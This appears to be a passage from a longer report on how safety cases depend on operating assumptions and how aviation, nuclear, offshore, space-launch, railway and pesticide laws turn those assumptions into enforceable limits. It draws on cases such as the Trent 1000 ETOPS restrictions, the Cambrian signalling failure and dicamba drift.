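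The FAA approves all three. The Code of Federal Regulations requires manufacturers to separate this approved material from any unapproved parts of the manual and to label it clearly. But approval does not turn a procedure into a limitation, and the duty in section 91.9 covers only limitations. Restarting an engine in a different order from the checklist therefore does not break section 91.9, although other rules or the airline's own orders may apply.

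Performance data can become binding if a limitation refers to it. For example, a table of weights and temperatures becomes binding when the limitations chapter prohibits flight above the weights in the table. Without such a limitation, the table is only informational.

The distinction matters for the safety argument because certification often relies on crews following procedures correctly and in time, an assumption that failed on the Boeing 737 MAX. Classifying an action as a procedure lets pilots use judgement when a situation differs from what the designers imagined, but it also makes the safety argument depend on how pilots behave.

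### Inspection intervals that the calculation depends on

Certification also assumes that airlines will carry out certain maintenance years after delivery. Manufacturers must supply maintenance instructions with each aircraft type. Airlines can adapt much of these in their own programmes, but a separate section, the airworthiness limitations, is mandatory. It sets replacement times for parts and inspection intervals for the structure, and American operating rules forbid flying an aircraft that is overdue for any of these replacements or inspections.

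Structural inspection intervals are based on how fast cracks grow. Suppose inspectors can first detect a crack when it is 5 millimetres long, and it takes another 12,000 flights to reach a dangerous length (both figures are invented). An inspection every 4,000 flights gives them three chances to find it. The manufacturer's claim that the structure is safe depends on those inspections, so the interval becomes a limit.

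Certification maintenance requirements do the same for hidden faults in aircraft systems. A backup valve, for example, may fail without anyone noticing, because the crew needs it only when the main valve fails. Let λ be the rate per flight hour at which the backup fails unnoticed, μ the rate at which the main valve fails, and H the number of flight hours between tests of the backup. If each test restores the backup to working order, the chance that it has already failed averages about λH/2. The rate at which the aircraft loses both valves is then roughly

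μ × λH/2.

With an invented failure rate of one per million hours for each valve and a target of one double failure per billion hours, the interval H can be at most 2,000 hours. An airline that stretched it to 4,000 hours would double the risk without changing any hardware, so the interval is mandatory.

ch-aviation's *FAA further limits Trent 1000 ETOPS* reports that airlines had to check part of the compressor in the Trent 1000, a Rolls-Royce engine for the Boeing 787, before the engine reached 2,000 cycles (a cycle is roughly one flight). The European regulator then shortened that interval. Aircraft with this engine later lost much of their permission to fly far from an airport.

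### How far from an airport

An aircraft with two engines can keep flying if one stops, but the crew has to reach an airport before the other stops too. The longer the aircraft flies on one engine, the greater the chance of losing both. Regulators therefore limit how far a twin-engine aircraft may fly from a suitable airport, under an approval called ETOPS (extended operations).

The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, describes one acceptable way to obtain the approval in AMC 20-6, *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Aeroplanes ETOPS Certification and Operation* (2010), but applicants may propose another. For most airliners, extended range begins 60 minutes' flying time from an adequate airport, measured at the approved speed for flight on one engine.

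The flight manual lists the maximum approved diversion time for a particular combination of aircraft and engine. The operator's approved diversion time applies to the airline, which must also satisfy the regulator about its maintenance, crew training and flight planning. An airline may therefore be limited to 180 minutes even when it flies a type approved for 330.

EASA defines the operator's diversion time for standard conditions and still air, so in practice the limit is a distance. At 400 knots, 180 minutes corresponds to 1,200 nautical miles. Against a 50-knot headwind, the same diversion would take about 3 hours 26 minutes. After an engine fails, the captain may also choose a different speed from the planned one if the situation calls for it. The limit restricts where the airline may plan to fly, but an actual diversion may take longer.

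### Calculating the diversion time

For diversion times up to 180 minutes, EASA uses the safety record to set an overall target of 0.3 fatal accidents per million flying hours from all causes. It allocates one hundredth of that, or 3 accidents per billion hours, to complete loss of thrust from independent causes, meaning that the two engines fail for unrelated reasons. Beyond 180 minutes, the target for such accidents is stricter, at 1 per billion hours, because modern engines shut down less often than the engines used to set the earlier figure.

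EASA's formula for a twin is

p = 2 × C × (T − t) × M × t ÷ T

where

- p is the chance per flight hour of losing both engines independently;
- C is the rate at which an engine shuts down in ordinary cruise;
- M is the rate at which it shuts down at maximum continuous thrust, the high power setting used after the other engine has failed;
- T is the planned length of the longest flight, in hours;
- t is the time in hours needed to reach a safe landing after the first failure.

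The first part, 2 × C × (T − t), is the chance that either engine stops while the crew still has t hours to fly. The second, M × t, is the chance that the surviving engine stops before the aircraft lands. Multiplying the two gives the chance that both engines stop during the flight, and dividing by T gives the chance per hour.

EASA derived C and M from ten years of manufacturers' records. The engine shutdown rate was about half the overall rate in cruise (C) and about twice the overall rate at maximum continuous thrust (M). If the overall rate is 0.010 per 1,000 engine hours, or one shutdown in 100,000 hours, then C is 0.005 and M is 0.020 per 1,000 hours.

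EASA's sample case is a 20-hour flight that loses an engine after 10 hours, with 10 hours left to fly. The chance of the first failure is 2 × 0.000005 × 10, or 1 in 10,000. The chance that the second engine then fails is 0.00002 × 10, or 2 in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives 2 in 100 million for the flight, and dividing by 20 hours gives 1 in a billion per hour, which just meets the target. This is also the worst case for a 20-hour flight, because the risk is proportional to the hours before the first failure multiplied by the hours after it, and that product is largest when the two are equal.

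The same formula can run in the other direction, to find the longest diversion that a given shutdown rate allows. These results keep the 20-hour flight and the target of 1 in a billion:

| Overall shutdown rate per 1,000 engine hours | Longest diversion that meets the target |
|---|---|
| 0.010 | 10 hours |
| 0.011 | 5 hours 50 minutes |
| 0.012 | 4 hours 28 minutes |
| 0.013 | 3 hours 37 minutes |
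| 0.014 | 3 hours |

A 40 per cent rise in the shutdown rate cuts the permitted diversion time by 70 per cent. The limit is so sensitive because the rate enters the formula twice, once for each engine. When the diversion is short compared with the flight, doubling the rate cuts the permitted time to about a quarter.

The formula covers only independent failures, and EASA acknowledges that most accidents involving engines have had other causes. For example, contaminated fuel can stop both engines, or the crew can mishandle the failure of one. Shortening t does little to reduce the risk from contaminated fuel. The diversion limit may also be set by another system, such as cargo-hold fire suppression, which works for only a limited time. An aircraft must therefore pass the calculation to qualify for a long diversion time, but it must also meet the regulator's other requirements.

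### How well anyone knows the shutdown rate

EASA normally expects an entirely new engine to accumulate 100,000 engine hours and 12 months of service before approval, and an engine derived from an earlier one to accumulate 50,000 hours. At the target rate of 0.010 per 1,000 engine hours, an engine type would average one shutdown in 100,000 hours. A type with twice that rate would average two, but if failures occur at random, it would still have a 41 per cent chance of having one or none, so the count alone cannot reliably distinguish the two.

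EASA therefore relies on engineering judgement as well as statistics. Its engineers examine each significant failure, ask what caused it and decide whether the proposed fix will work, so the assumed rate depends partly on their predictions about fixes.

A manufacturer can also seek approval before the engine has any service record. One test for this runs the engine through 3,000 cycles from take-off to landing, with its rotors unbalanced to make it vibrate. It also includes three simulated diversions at maximum continuous thrust, each as long as the diversion time the manufacturer wants. For a 330-minute limit, the diversions total sixteen and a half hours, which is too short to establish directly the failure rate used in the risk model, one per 50,000 hours at that thrust. The test can expose wear and weak parts, but three diversions cannot cover every combination of temperature and altitude.

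Regulators continue to monitor the fleet's average shutdown rate after approval. Under the guidance, the approval also depends on a document that specifies the required build of the aircraft and engine, any special inspections and any life limits for parts. If reliability drops or a serious defect appears, EASA expects the authority to begin a special evaluation, restrict operations if necessary and order corrective action.

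### The Trent 1000 loses three hours

In April 2018 the FAA cut the maximum diversion time for Boeing 787s with certain Trent 1000 engines from 330 minutes to 140, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2018). The 330-minute limit had allowed routes that stayed within that flying time of an airport on a single engine (Australian Aviation, *FAA curtails Trent-powered 787 ETOPS flights over blade failure concerns*, 2018).

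The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) reports that several engines had failed over the previous year and that inspectors had found cracked blades in many others. Rolls-Royce then discovered that one row of compressor blades resonated at high thrust at certain temperatures and altitudes. Fatigue from the vibration built up until a blade broke.

When one engine stops, the crew normally raises the other to maximum continuous thrust and may leave it there for hours during the diversion. The surviving engine would therefore run under the conditions that damaged its blades, and if those blades had already cracked, it would be even more likely to fail before landing.

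In the European formula, this casts doubt on the estimate of M, the shutdown rate at maximum continuous thrust. If C stays at 0.005 per 1,000 hours while M doubles from 0.020 to 0.040, the longest acceptable diversion on a 20-hour flight falls from 10 hours to 2 hours 56 minutes. The doubling is hypothetical, and the FAA's directive does not derive its 140 minutes from this formula or any other. But the example shows how a fleet's ordinary cruise record could look reassuring while the permitted diversion time was far too long.

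The defect also weakened the assumption that engines fail independently. Two engines on one aircraft have often flown many of the same flights, so if fatigue breaks a blade in one, a blade in the other may break soon after. Multiplying the two engines' failure rates would then understate the risk of both failing.

The directive took effect on 17 April and gave operators three days to put the new limit in the limitations chapter of the flight manual, which they could do by inserting a copy of the directive. The FAA estimated the cost at $85 per aircraft for an hour of work on the manual, excluding any longer routes or cancelled flights. It counted 14 affected aircraft on the American register, but its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2018) put the worldwide total at about 262 aircraft and 21 operators.

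The limitations chapter also forbade planned weights above those in a new table in the performance chapter, which made the table binding. On 26 April the FAA replaced the first directive with one that corrected the figures. For a 787-9 with one version of the engine, the highest planned weight on entering the ETOPS part of a flight was about 226 tonnes in standard temperatures or colder, or 193 tonnes if icing was forecast. At 25 degrees above standard without icing, it was 191 tonnes, down from 194 in the first directive, and in hotter air the aircraft could not fly ETOPS. A lighter aircraft needs less thrust to stay up on one engine, so the weight limits probably served to keep the remaining engine away from the damaging conditions, while the 140-minute limit restricted how long it would have to run at high thrust.

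The new directive also contained planning guidance that listed steps for checking a route against the tables. Airlines could presumably have met the limits by following different steps. However, the FAA prohibited all ETOPS flights with engines at three thrust ratings, regardless of how airlines planned them.

Because the fatigue was cumulative, the regulators could exempt engines that had little of it. On 19 April the FAA allowed aircraft with new or refurbished blades in both engines to continue unrestricted ETOPS flights until they reached 300 cycles. Airlines could count those cycles from their own records, and the exemption gave them an incentive to replace the blades.

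The FAA called the restriction an interim measure while the manufacturer developed a modification. In January 2019 it extended limits to an older group of Trent 1000 engines, after Rolls-Royce found a less severe form of the same vibration in them. Some 787-8s have one engine from the older group and one from another. The FAA requires their operators to meet every ETOPS limitation that applies to either engine, because the crew cannot know in advance which one will fail.

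## How the law makes an assumption enforceable

An airline that ignores a limitation in its flight manual breaks the law only because section 91.9 requires it to comply. Any industry that relies on operating conditions needs a similar provision. The provision's wording determines how much of the safety argument becomes binding, who can change the binding part, and what happens to an operator that departs from it.

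Lawmakers have bound operators in at least four ways. They have attached a list of limits to the licence, ordered the operator to follow its whole safety case, held it to the statements in its licence application, or let the regulator write conditions for one operator at a time.

### Limits under a nuclear licence

The technical specifications for American nuclear reactors are the clearest example of a list, which staff, inspectors and courts can all read. The licensee needs the NRC's approval to change a limit. If the reactor fails to meet a limit, the licensee must follow the listed remedy or shut the reactor down.

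Condition 23 of a British nuclear licence, one of the 36 standard conditions in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), requires the licensee to identify the necessary limits in its own safety case and to comply with them "at all times". The licence itself does not list the limits. According to ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)*, updated in August 2026, "at all times" may mean one check per shift if the safety case supports that.

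The licensee can change most of these limits itself, but Condition 22 requires it to control modifications, including alterations to a safety case, and classify them by their importance for safety. ONR may require the licensee to get its consent before each stage of a modification. If ONR wants direct control over a particular operating rule, it can require the licensee to submit the rule for approval. Once ONR has approved the rule, the licensee may not alter it without ONR's agreement. ONR can agree to suspend the rule temporarily, but the licensee must justify the suspension, say how long it will last and describe the temporary procedures.

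After a breach, ONR expects the licensee to act promptly, report and investigate it, and take the lessons into account in the safety cases for its other facilities too. Under Condition 31, ONR can order the licensee to shut down any plant or process on the site, and the licensee then needs ONR's consent to restart it. ONR doesn't have to prove a breach before using this power.

### A duty to follow the whole safety case

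Britain's 2015 regulations for offshore oil and gas installations require the operator or owner to ensure that people follow the procedures and arrangements in the current safety case, wherever these may affect human safety or the environment. Failing to do so is a crime unless the accused proves one of two defences. The first is that following the procedure would not have been in the best interests of people's safety and there was too little time to revise the safety case. The second is that someone else failed in a legal duty and the accused had taken all reasonable precautions.

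The defence for urgent departures from procedure is sensible, because a procedure written for normal operation may be dangerous during a fire. It doesn't help a duty holder that has known for months that a procedure is wrong, because the duty holder had time to revise the safety case.

The duty holder writes revisions to the safety case, but a material change takes effect only after the regulator accepts it. The duty holder must normally submit the proposal at least three months ahead. The regulator can also order a revision, and it can suspend the safety case if it doesn't accept the revision it receives. The installation may not operate during the suspension.

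Australia's wording is broader because it isn't confined to procedures and arrangements. The Australian Government's *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024* (2024) prohibit anyone from carrying out an activity at an offshore facility "in a manner that is contrary to" the safety case in force. (The government has since updated the regulations, and this paragraph describes the original December 2024 text.) Breach is an offence of strict liability, so a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to depart from the safety case or was careless. The criminal penalty is 100 penalty units and the civil penalty is 1,000. A penalty unit is a sum of money that Australian law adjusts from time to time. Individual workers commit a separate offence if they fail to comply with a safety requirement that applies to them.

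The operator must keep a copy of the safety case where everyone at the facility can readily access it, which the Nimrod operators could not do with theirs.

An Australian operator that wants to work differently from its safety case can either submit a revised safety case to the regulator, NOPSEMA, or ask it for written consent to depart from the current one. If NOPSEMA rejects the revision, the current safety case stays in force. NOPSEMA may consent to a departure only if it is satisfied that the departure will not create a significant new risk or significantly increase an existing one. The section that creates the offence does not include a defence for urgent departures, as British law does, although defences in general criminal law may still apply.

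NOPSEMA can also withdraw its acceptance of a safety case, and nobody may work at the facility without an accepted one. The grounds for withdrawal include failing to submit a required revision and breaching the safety duties in the parent Act. Working contrary to the safety case is not a listed ground, but a serious departure from it would probably breach those duties.

The drawback of binding an operator to everything in its safety case is that the same offence covers commitments of very different importance. For example, an Australian safety case must specify both the medical supplies on board and how often staff test the pipelines' emergency shut-down valves. The operator also has a reason to write vaguely, since each added detail is another commitment it can breach. The Australian Government limits this vagueness by prescribing what a safety case must contain. NOPSEMA can also ask for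 more information on any required matter. If the operator supplies everything requested on time, the answers become part of the safety case.

### Statements in a launch licence application

An American company that wants to launch rockets tells the FAA in its licence application how it will do so. Section 450.211 of the federal regulations (eCFR) makes the company responsible for the "continuing accuracy" of those statements for the whole term of the licence.

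The section, which CustomsMobile reproduces, also requires the licensee to apply to modify its licence if it proposes to launch in a way the licence doesn't authorise, or if a statement material to public safety is no longer accurate and complete or no longer reflects its actual procedures. A change is material if, for example, it affects the class of payload or the type of vehicle. An older rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) explicitly required operators to conduct launches in accordance with their applications, a requirement close to the offshore duty to follow the safety case.

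In September 2024 the FAA (2024) proposed $633,009 in civil penalties against SpaceX for allegedly failing to follow its licence requirements during two launches in 2023. In May 2023 SpaceX had asked to revise its communications plan to add a new launch control room and drop a poll, taken two hours before launch, in which the launch team confirms it is ready. According to AP's *FAA wants to fine SpaceX $633,000 for alleged safety violations during 2 Florida launches* (2024), the FAA alleged that SpaceX used the new room that June without approval and skipped the poll. A month later, SpaceX allegedly launched another rocket using a new fuel facility that the FAA had not yet approved. The FAA sought $175,000 for each of the two alleged June violations and the remaining $283,009 for the fuel facility.

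Before the June launch, the FAA knew what SpaceX wanted to change. Its complaint was that SpaceX went ahead without waiting for an answer. The FAA didn't have to argue that the new control room was worse than the old one, or that anything had gone wrong during the launch. This makes a duty tied to the application fairly easy to enforce, but a company can also face a penalty for a change that the regulator might later have approved.

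Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, called the announcement "More lawfare" (Fortune, 2024). The penalties were only proposed, so they do not establish that SpaceX broke its licence.

The FAA can check some of these statements directly. Under the rules in the eCFR, a licensee must let federal officials observe its launch activities and must give the FAA a console, or another acceptable means, for following the countdown and communications. An official who is listening can tell whether the launch team has held its poll.

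### Conditions for one operator

A regulator can also read an operator's risk assessment and write conditions to fit it. Aviation regulators authorise some drone flights this way. Suppose a company wants to inspect power lines with a drone that flies out of the pilot's sight. Its risk assessment assumes that few people will be underneath. The regulator agrees, except where the route crosses a village that holds a market on Saturdays. It authorises the flights on condition that the company doesn't fly over the village on market days.

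The condition in this invented case is short and easy to check, and it doesn't restrict drone operators anywhere else. It also turns the company's prediction about people on the ground into a rule about when the company flies, which it can control.

The Australian Government gives its offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, a power of this kind. When NOPSEMA accepts a safety case or a revision, it may impose limitations or conditions on the facility or on activities at the facility, and it must give its reasons. The operator can't remove a condition by revising its safety case, because NOPSEMA must accept the revision too. Breaching a condition without NOPSEMA's written consent is the same offence as breaching the safety case and carries the same penalties.

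This method requires someone at the regulator to understand each operation well enough to see what is missing. NOPSEMA has 90 days to decide on a new safety case or tell the operator that it needs more time, while the people who wrote the case may have worked at the facility for years.

### A door that nobody listed

All four methods work well when somebody has written the assumption down. An invented case shows what can happen when nobody has. At a plant, a door separates the pump room from the control room. The fire analysis concludes that smoke from a pump room fire will take half an hour to reach the control room, which gives staff time to shut everything down. This holds only if the door is shut. Nobody made a rule about the door because the pumps were so loud that staff always kept it shut. Then the owner installs quieter pumps, and staff start propping the door open in hot weather,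 so they can no longer count on having half an hour.

This case has two versions. In one, a calculation deep in the safety file relies on the door being shut, but nobody has copied this into a list of limits. In the other, the analyst drew two separate rooms, and no document mentions a door. The table applies the wording of each law to a plant of the kind that law covers. A court might read some of these provisions differently.

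| Legal basis | A calculation treats the door as shut | No document mentions the door |
|---|---|---|
| US technical specifications | No breach of the specifications, since the door isn't listed | No breach of the specifications |
| UK nuclear licence | Breach of an implicit limit | Probably a breach, either of an implicit limit or of the duty to identify it |
| UK offshore duty to follow the safety case | Breach only if a shut door counts as an "arrangement" that the case describes | No breach of this duty |
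| Australian ban on work contrary to the safety case | Probably a breach | Hard to show a breach |
| US launch application | Licensee must seek a modification if the calculation is in the application and the change is material | Doubtful, because nobody made a statement about the door |
| Conditions for one operator | Breach only if the regulator noticed the door and wrote a condition | No breach unless the regulator noticed the door on a visit and wrote a condition |

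The British nuclear licence works best here because the Office for Nuclear Regulation applies Condition 23 to implicit limits too. If the licensee replies that its safety case sets no limit on the door, it more or less admits that it failed to identify a limit necessary for safety.

Both offshore regimes also impose backup duties that can apply even when no document mentions the source of the risk. In Australia, it is an offence to continue an activity after a significant increase in risk that the safety case doesn't provide for. In Britain, a duty holder whose activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident must reduce that risk as far as is reasonably practicable, suspending the activity if necessary, and tell the regulator within 24 hours of taking those measures. These duties cover the open door if it adds enough to the risk.

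But duties based on risk are harder to enforce. To show a breach, an inspector would have to redo the fire analysis with the door open and persuade a court that the increase in risk was significant. If the safety case had required the door to stay shut, the inspector would only have to check whether it was shut.

These duties also don't help staff who prop the door open without knowing that anything depends on keeping it shut. The best chance of catching the problem came earlier, when the owner decided to replace the pumps. A British nuclear licensee has to assess a modification that may affect safety before making it. An Australian offshore operator has to submit a revised safety case if the existing one doesn't adequately address a proposed modification. Either review could have uncovered the assumption if somebody had asked what people would do differently once the room was quiet.

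### Why a breach does not always lead to prosecution

According to ONR, a common misconception about Condition 23 is that ONR will normally prosecute a breach of an operating rule. Its decisions depend on factors including the hazard, how far the licensee lost control and how much the licensee was to blame. ONR applies the same factors to limits that the licensee never labelled as operating rules.

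When a licensee reports that it has exceeded a limit, ONR considers:

- the potential consequences for safety;
- the degree of loss of control;
- how far the licensee was responsible for that loss;
- how long the breach went undiscovered;
- whether it had happened before, or the licensee had failed to act on earlier lessons.

Suppose the invented plant is nuclear and a visiting contractor props the door open. A supervisor finds it twenty minutes later, shuts it and reports the breach. ONR would have little reason to do more than check that the licensee had learned from it. If the door had stood open all summer, after an internal audit had warned managers about it the year before, the licensee would have broken the same limit, but every item except perhaps the first would count more heavily against it.

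There are good reasons for this discretion. ONR depends on licensees to report their own breaches, and they would probably report fewer if every report led to prosecution. The breadth of Condition 23 also makes automatic prosecution unworkable. A safety case for a large plant contains a great many implicit limits, and a licensee that searched its calculations for them could uncover breaches for which it would then be prosecuted.

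Where prosecution is discretionary, operators may come to think that breaches have no consequences. That risk is smaller if other consequences reliably follow. A British nuclear licensee that escapes prosecution still has to correct, investigate and report the breach, and ONR can still shut the plant down. The Australian offence also leaves room for discretion, because somebody still has to decide to bring a case, even though strict liability makes it easier to prove.

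### Keeping every limit is not enough

British safety law generally requires operators to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Roughly, the operator has to keep adding precautions until the next one would cost far more than its safety benefit would justify. ONR warns that complying with operating rules doesn't automatically meet this standard. A limit marks the edge of what the analysis has shown to be acceptable, and some ways of operating within it are much safer than others.

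Suppose a reactor's yearly chance of a serious accident is 1 in 100,000 when everything works, 5 in 100,000 while a pump is under repair, 4 in 100,000 while a backup generator is under repair, and 40 in 100,000 while both are (all figures are invented). The rules allow a day for each repair and don't forbid doing both at once. If the licensee does both on the same day, the reactor runs for one day at 39 in 100,000 above its normal level. If the licensee does them on successive days, the reactor runs for one day at 4 above and one day at 3 above, a total of 7. Both schedules stay within every limit, but moving one repair by a day cuts the added risk by about 82 per cent and costs almost nothing. A licensee that does both repairs at once has therefore probably not reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

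A rule against doing both repairs together would be a good one, but a plant has thousands of components, and nobody can write a rule for every bad combination. ONR therefore wants licensees to track the plant's operation and configuration as well, for example with risk monitors, which recalculate the risk as equipment goes in and out of service. It also wants operating instructions that keep the plant as far as possible from its safety limits.

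Australian offshore law has a similar safeguard. Under section 2.29 of the regulations, neither NOPSEMA's acceptance of a safety case nor compliance with it reduces the operator's general safety duties under the parent Act. An operator charged with breaching those duties can't defend itself simply by showing that it did everything its safety case required.

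## Conditions that other people must keep

The laws described so far mostly bind a company that holds a licence or a safety case. Many safety arguments also depend on people the company doesn't employ, such as a customer's signallers, a farmer with a sprayer or a doctor writing a prescription. Whether they keep a condition depends partly on the law, but also on whether they know about the condition, whether they can keep it, and how much money or effort it takes.

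### Railway conditions passed from supplier to operator

A company that makes signalling equipment may sell it to railways in several countries without running any of them. The European standard EN 50129 divides the safety argument to suit. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes three kinds of safety case under the standard:

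- A generic product safety case aims to show that a reusable product meets a safety target.
- A generic application safety case covers a collection of products working together in one type of use.
- A specific application safety case covers a single installation, such as one railway line.

An application condition is something that the writer of one of these safety cases leaves to someone else. For instance, the maker of a trackside computer might show that it is safe as long as its cabinet stays below 60 °C (an invented figure). The integrator, which assembles the whole signalling system, can fit a fan and an alarm that stops trains if the cabinet overheats, or it can pass the condition on to the railway as a rule that staff must clean the air filter every month. The condition can be lost at each handover, and the integrator and the railway cannot pass it on if the maker never wrote it down.

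### A check that the signallers carried out

On the Cambrian lines in Wales, a computer called the radio block centre sends each train permission to proceed and a maximum speed, and equipment on the train enforces the speed. In October 2017 seven temporary speed restrictions were in force, all to give people at level crossings enough warning of approaching trains. Late on 19 October the radio block centre restarted itself, as it did ten to twelve times a year, and lost the restrictions. The next morning a train went through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, but no accident resulted.

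The supplier, Ansaldo STS, knew that restarting the radio block centre would wipe the temporary restrictions from its memory. A second system, GEST, kept a copy and sent it back automatically. But the signalling had to meet safety integrity level 4, the strictest of four levels, and Ansaldo had designed GEST only to level 2. To make up the difference, Ansaldo relied on signallers employed by the railway's owner, Network Rail. After every restart, they had to compare the restrictions on the GEST screen with a printed list before letting trains run again.

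This was in substance an application condition, and a fairly good one. It applied to a small group of trained staff at one site, took a few minutes to meet, and came just before they clicked a button to restart the service. According to RAIB, the staff followed their established process that night. They clicked the button because the screen showed every restriction in place.

The screen was wrong because the same GEST software sent the restrictions to the radio block centre and supplied the screen's information about which restrictions the centre was holding. When the software stopped, probably because of a corrupted database, the radio block centre received nothing and the screen went on displaying the data from before the restart. The software should also have kept the button locked, but the same fault unlocked it.

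Suppose, using invented figures, that the upload fails once in 1,000 restarts and signallers overlook a wrong display once in 100. If the two failures are independent, trains run without their restrictions after one restart in 100,000, or about once in 9,000 years at eleven restarts a year. If the fault that stops the upload also freezes the screen, the signallers' care makes no difference, and trains run without their restrictions about once in 90 years.

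### How the condition behind the check was lost

The check could work only if the data for the screen took a different path from the data for the radio block centre. RAIB found no explicit requirement for this in either the system requirements or the software requirements. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements and a team in Spain developed the software. RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably didn't know that the data needed separate paths. Ansaldo's hazard log required the screen always to match the data received from the radio block centre, but nothing in the test meant to confirm this would have done so.

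There was also no generic product safety case for GEST. Under the guidance, such a document should define the conditions under which the product meets its safety target, so it would have been the natural place to record the need for separate paths. Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent assessor, raised its absence as a comment of the most serious kind. Ansaldo replied that its French client, SNCF, for which it was developing the same product, had not required one. Ansaldo supplied SNCF's review of a wider system instead, and the assessor closed the comment.

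The French project was still unfinished. Its signallers would not have GEST terminals, so after a restart they would have had to ask track maintenance staff elsewhere to check the restrictions. To avoid this, the designers moved the French restrictions into memory that survives a restart, which also removed the weakness. Ansaldo could have made the same change in Wales, but it told RAIB that it had not considered this necessary because the Welsh signallers were already doing the check.

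Hitachi STS, which took over Ansaldo, told RAIB that nobody could have prepared a product safety case for GEST because it runs on commercially available hardware and software. This defence is weak because RAIB would have accepted an equivalent document, and the important part, the statement of conditions, doesn't depend on who made the computer.

Train drivers might also have caught the problem. They had to read weekly notices of temporary restrictions and report any missing from their displays. Three drivers went over the line that morning without reporting a problem, and a fourth reported one only after passing through the restriction. RAIB notes that staff rely heavily on the displayed speed, which may override what they remember from the notices. That reliance seems natural when the display is nearly always right, but it makes drivers a poor backup when the display is wrong.

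After the incident, control centre staff had to enter every restriction by hand after a restart and send a test train over the line. A later instruction replaced this with a second restart and a check against a separate data logger, so the signallers' condition was finally supported by an independent source. RAIB still recommended a technical solution to end the reliance on procedures. In a letter from the rail regulator, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, Stewart (2024) lists that recommendation as closed.

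### A herbicide label as law

The signallers could easily keep their condition, but it didn't do what the designers thought. American farmers who sprayed the weedkiller dicamba had conditions that addressed the danger directly but were very hard to keep.

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act makes it unlawful to use a registered pesticide in a way that is inconsistent with its labelling. The manufacturer proposes the label, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves it, and every user must follow it. EPA can therefore approve a dangerous product on the basis that users will keep to the limits on its label, much as an aviation regulator relies on the limitations in a flight manual.

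The herbicide dicamba kills many broadleaf plants and drifts easily, as droplets in the wind or as vapour hours or days after spraying. For decades farmers used it mostly before crops came up. Then the seed company Monsanto developed soybeans and cotton that tolerate it, and manufacturers reformulated dicamba to evaporate less. In 2016 EPA granted a two-year approval for spraying it over growing crops. *National Family Farm Coalition v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (Fletcher, 2020), a federal appeals court opinion, recounts what followed.

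EPA had expected the formulations and label limits to "eliminate any offsite exposures". In the 2017 season, state agriculture departments investigated 2,708 formal complaints of damage, and university weed scientists estimated that drift had damaged 3.6 million acres of soybeans, about 4 per cent of the American crop. EPA approved a stricter label for 2018. In October 2018, it extended the approval by two years and tightened the label again.

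The table compares the original label with the October 2018 one and with the label EPA approved in 2026.

| Limit | 2017 season | 2019 and 2020 seasons | 2026 and 2027 seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | No more than 15 mph | 3 to 10 mph | 3 to 10 mph |
| Time of day | Any time without a temperature inversion | From 1 hour after sunrise to 2 hours before sunset, with no inversion | The same |
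| Rain | None expected within 24 hours | No rain likely to cause runoff within 24 hours | None expected within 48 hours |
| Downwind buffer | 110 feet | 110 feet, plus 57 feet on all sides in some counties | 240 feet, or less with extra protections |

A temperature inversion traps air near the ground, so vapour stays concentrated and can travel a long way. The limits on wind and time of day guard against this and against drifting droplets. Each limit has a good reason behind it, but combining them causes problems.

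### Forty-seven hours in June

Two specialists at Purdue University calculated how often the weather at one place in Indiana had allowed legal spraying in June 2018, under a label less strict than the one that followed. They found 47 hours, spread over ten days, and only two of those days had eight or more hours. Their count was generous in one respect, because they took account of rain that fell but ignored the rule against spraying when rain was forecast.

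A farmer can't know in advance which hours will be legal. If a contractor needs 60 hours to spray all its customers' fields and fewer are legal, it has to leave some of the weeds or violate the label, and weeds that survive a few weeks in early summer are much harder to kill. A grain producer in Kentucky described a field surrounded by sensitive crops. Wind from any direction blew towards one of them, and the label also prohibited spraying in still air, so he concluded that there was "no legal way to spray this field".

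The same producer told EPA that violators saw the fines as a cost of doing business. That view was rational if fines were small and detection unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a farmer would lose $20,000 of soybeans by waiting, faces a $2,000 fine for spraying, and has a one in ten chance of being caught. His average fine for spraying is then $200, compared with a $20,000 loss from waiting. An Indiana official estimated that only one in ten farmers with dicamba damage filed a formal complaint, and even a complaint doesn't prove which neighbour sprayed or whether he violated the label.

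### What the court held

In June 2020 the court overturned the approval. It found, among other faults, that EPA had "entirely failed to acknowledge" the evidence that users would not follow the label. EPA had relied on the label's limits to control drift. In terms of the two-premise argument, EPA had examined the risk if farmers complied but had not addressed whether they would.

On compliance, the court held only that EPA couldn't ignore evidence in its own files. It didn't bar regulators from ever relying on a label, or require them to assume widespread disobedience. The court also found that EPA had understated the damage and had ignored economic and social costs, including the pressure on farmers to plant dicamba-tolerant soybeans to protect themselves from their neighbours' spraying.

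Compliance looked better in a survey by the Illinois Fertilizer and Chemical Association, in which about 66 per cent of respondents said their operators had been able to follow the label effectively, 28 per cent said most of the time, and 6 per cent said no. The respondents were commercial applicators reporting on their own businesses, so the answers probably overstate compliance with the law. Even so, about a third said their operators couldn't always comply, which is a large share when a single failure can damage crops a mile away.

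A stricter limit can make a product more dangerous in practice. Narrowing the permitted hours reduces the harm from each legal application but increases the number of illegal ones. Whether total harm falls depends on how many people stop complying, which EPA had not estimated.

### The 2026 approval

EPA approved the products again a few months after the ruling. In *CBD v. EPA* (2024), a federal court in Arizona restated the 2020 finding about the label. It overturned the new approval partly because EPA had not given the public the required opportunity to comment. In February 2026 EPA approved three products for a third time.

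EPA's *Registration of Dicamba for Use on Dicamba-Tolerant Crops* says that "the label is the law" and warns of fines and, for knowing violations, prosecution. Besides the limits in the table, the new label halves the amount a farmer may spray in a year, to one pound per acre. Farmers may not spray when the temperature will reach 95°F (35°C), and between 85°F and 95°F they may treat only half of their unsprayed acres at a time. They must also add twice as much of an agent that reduces evaporation.

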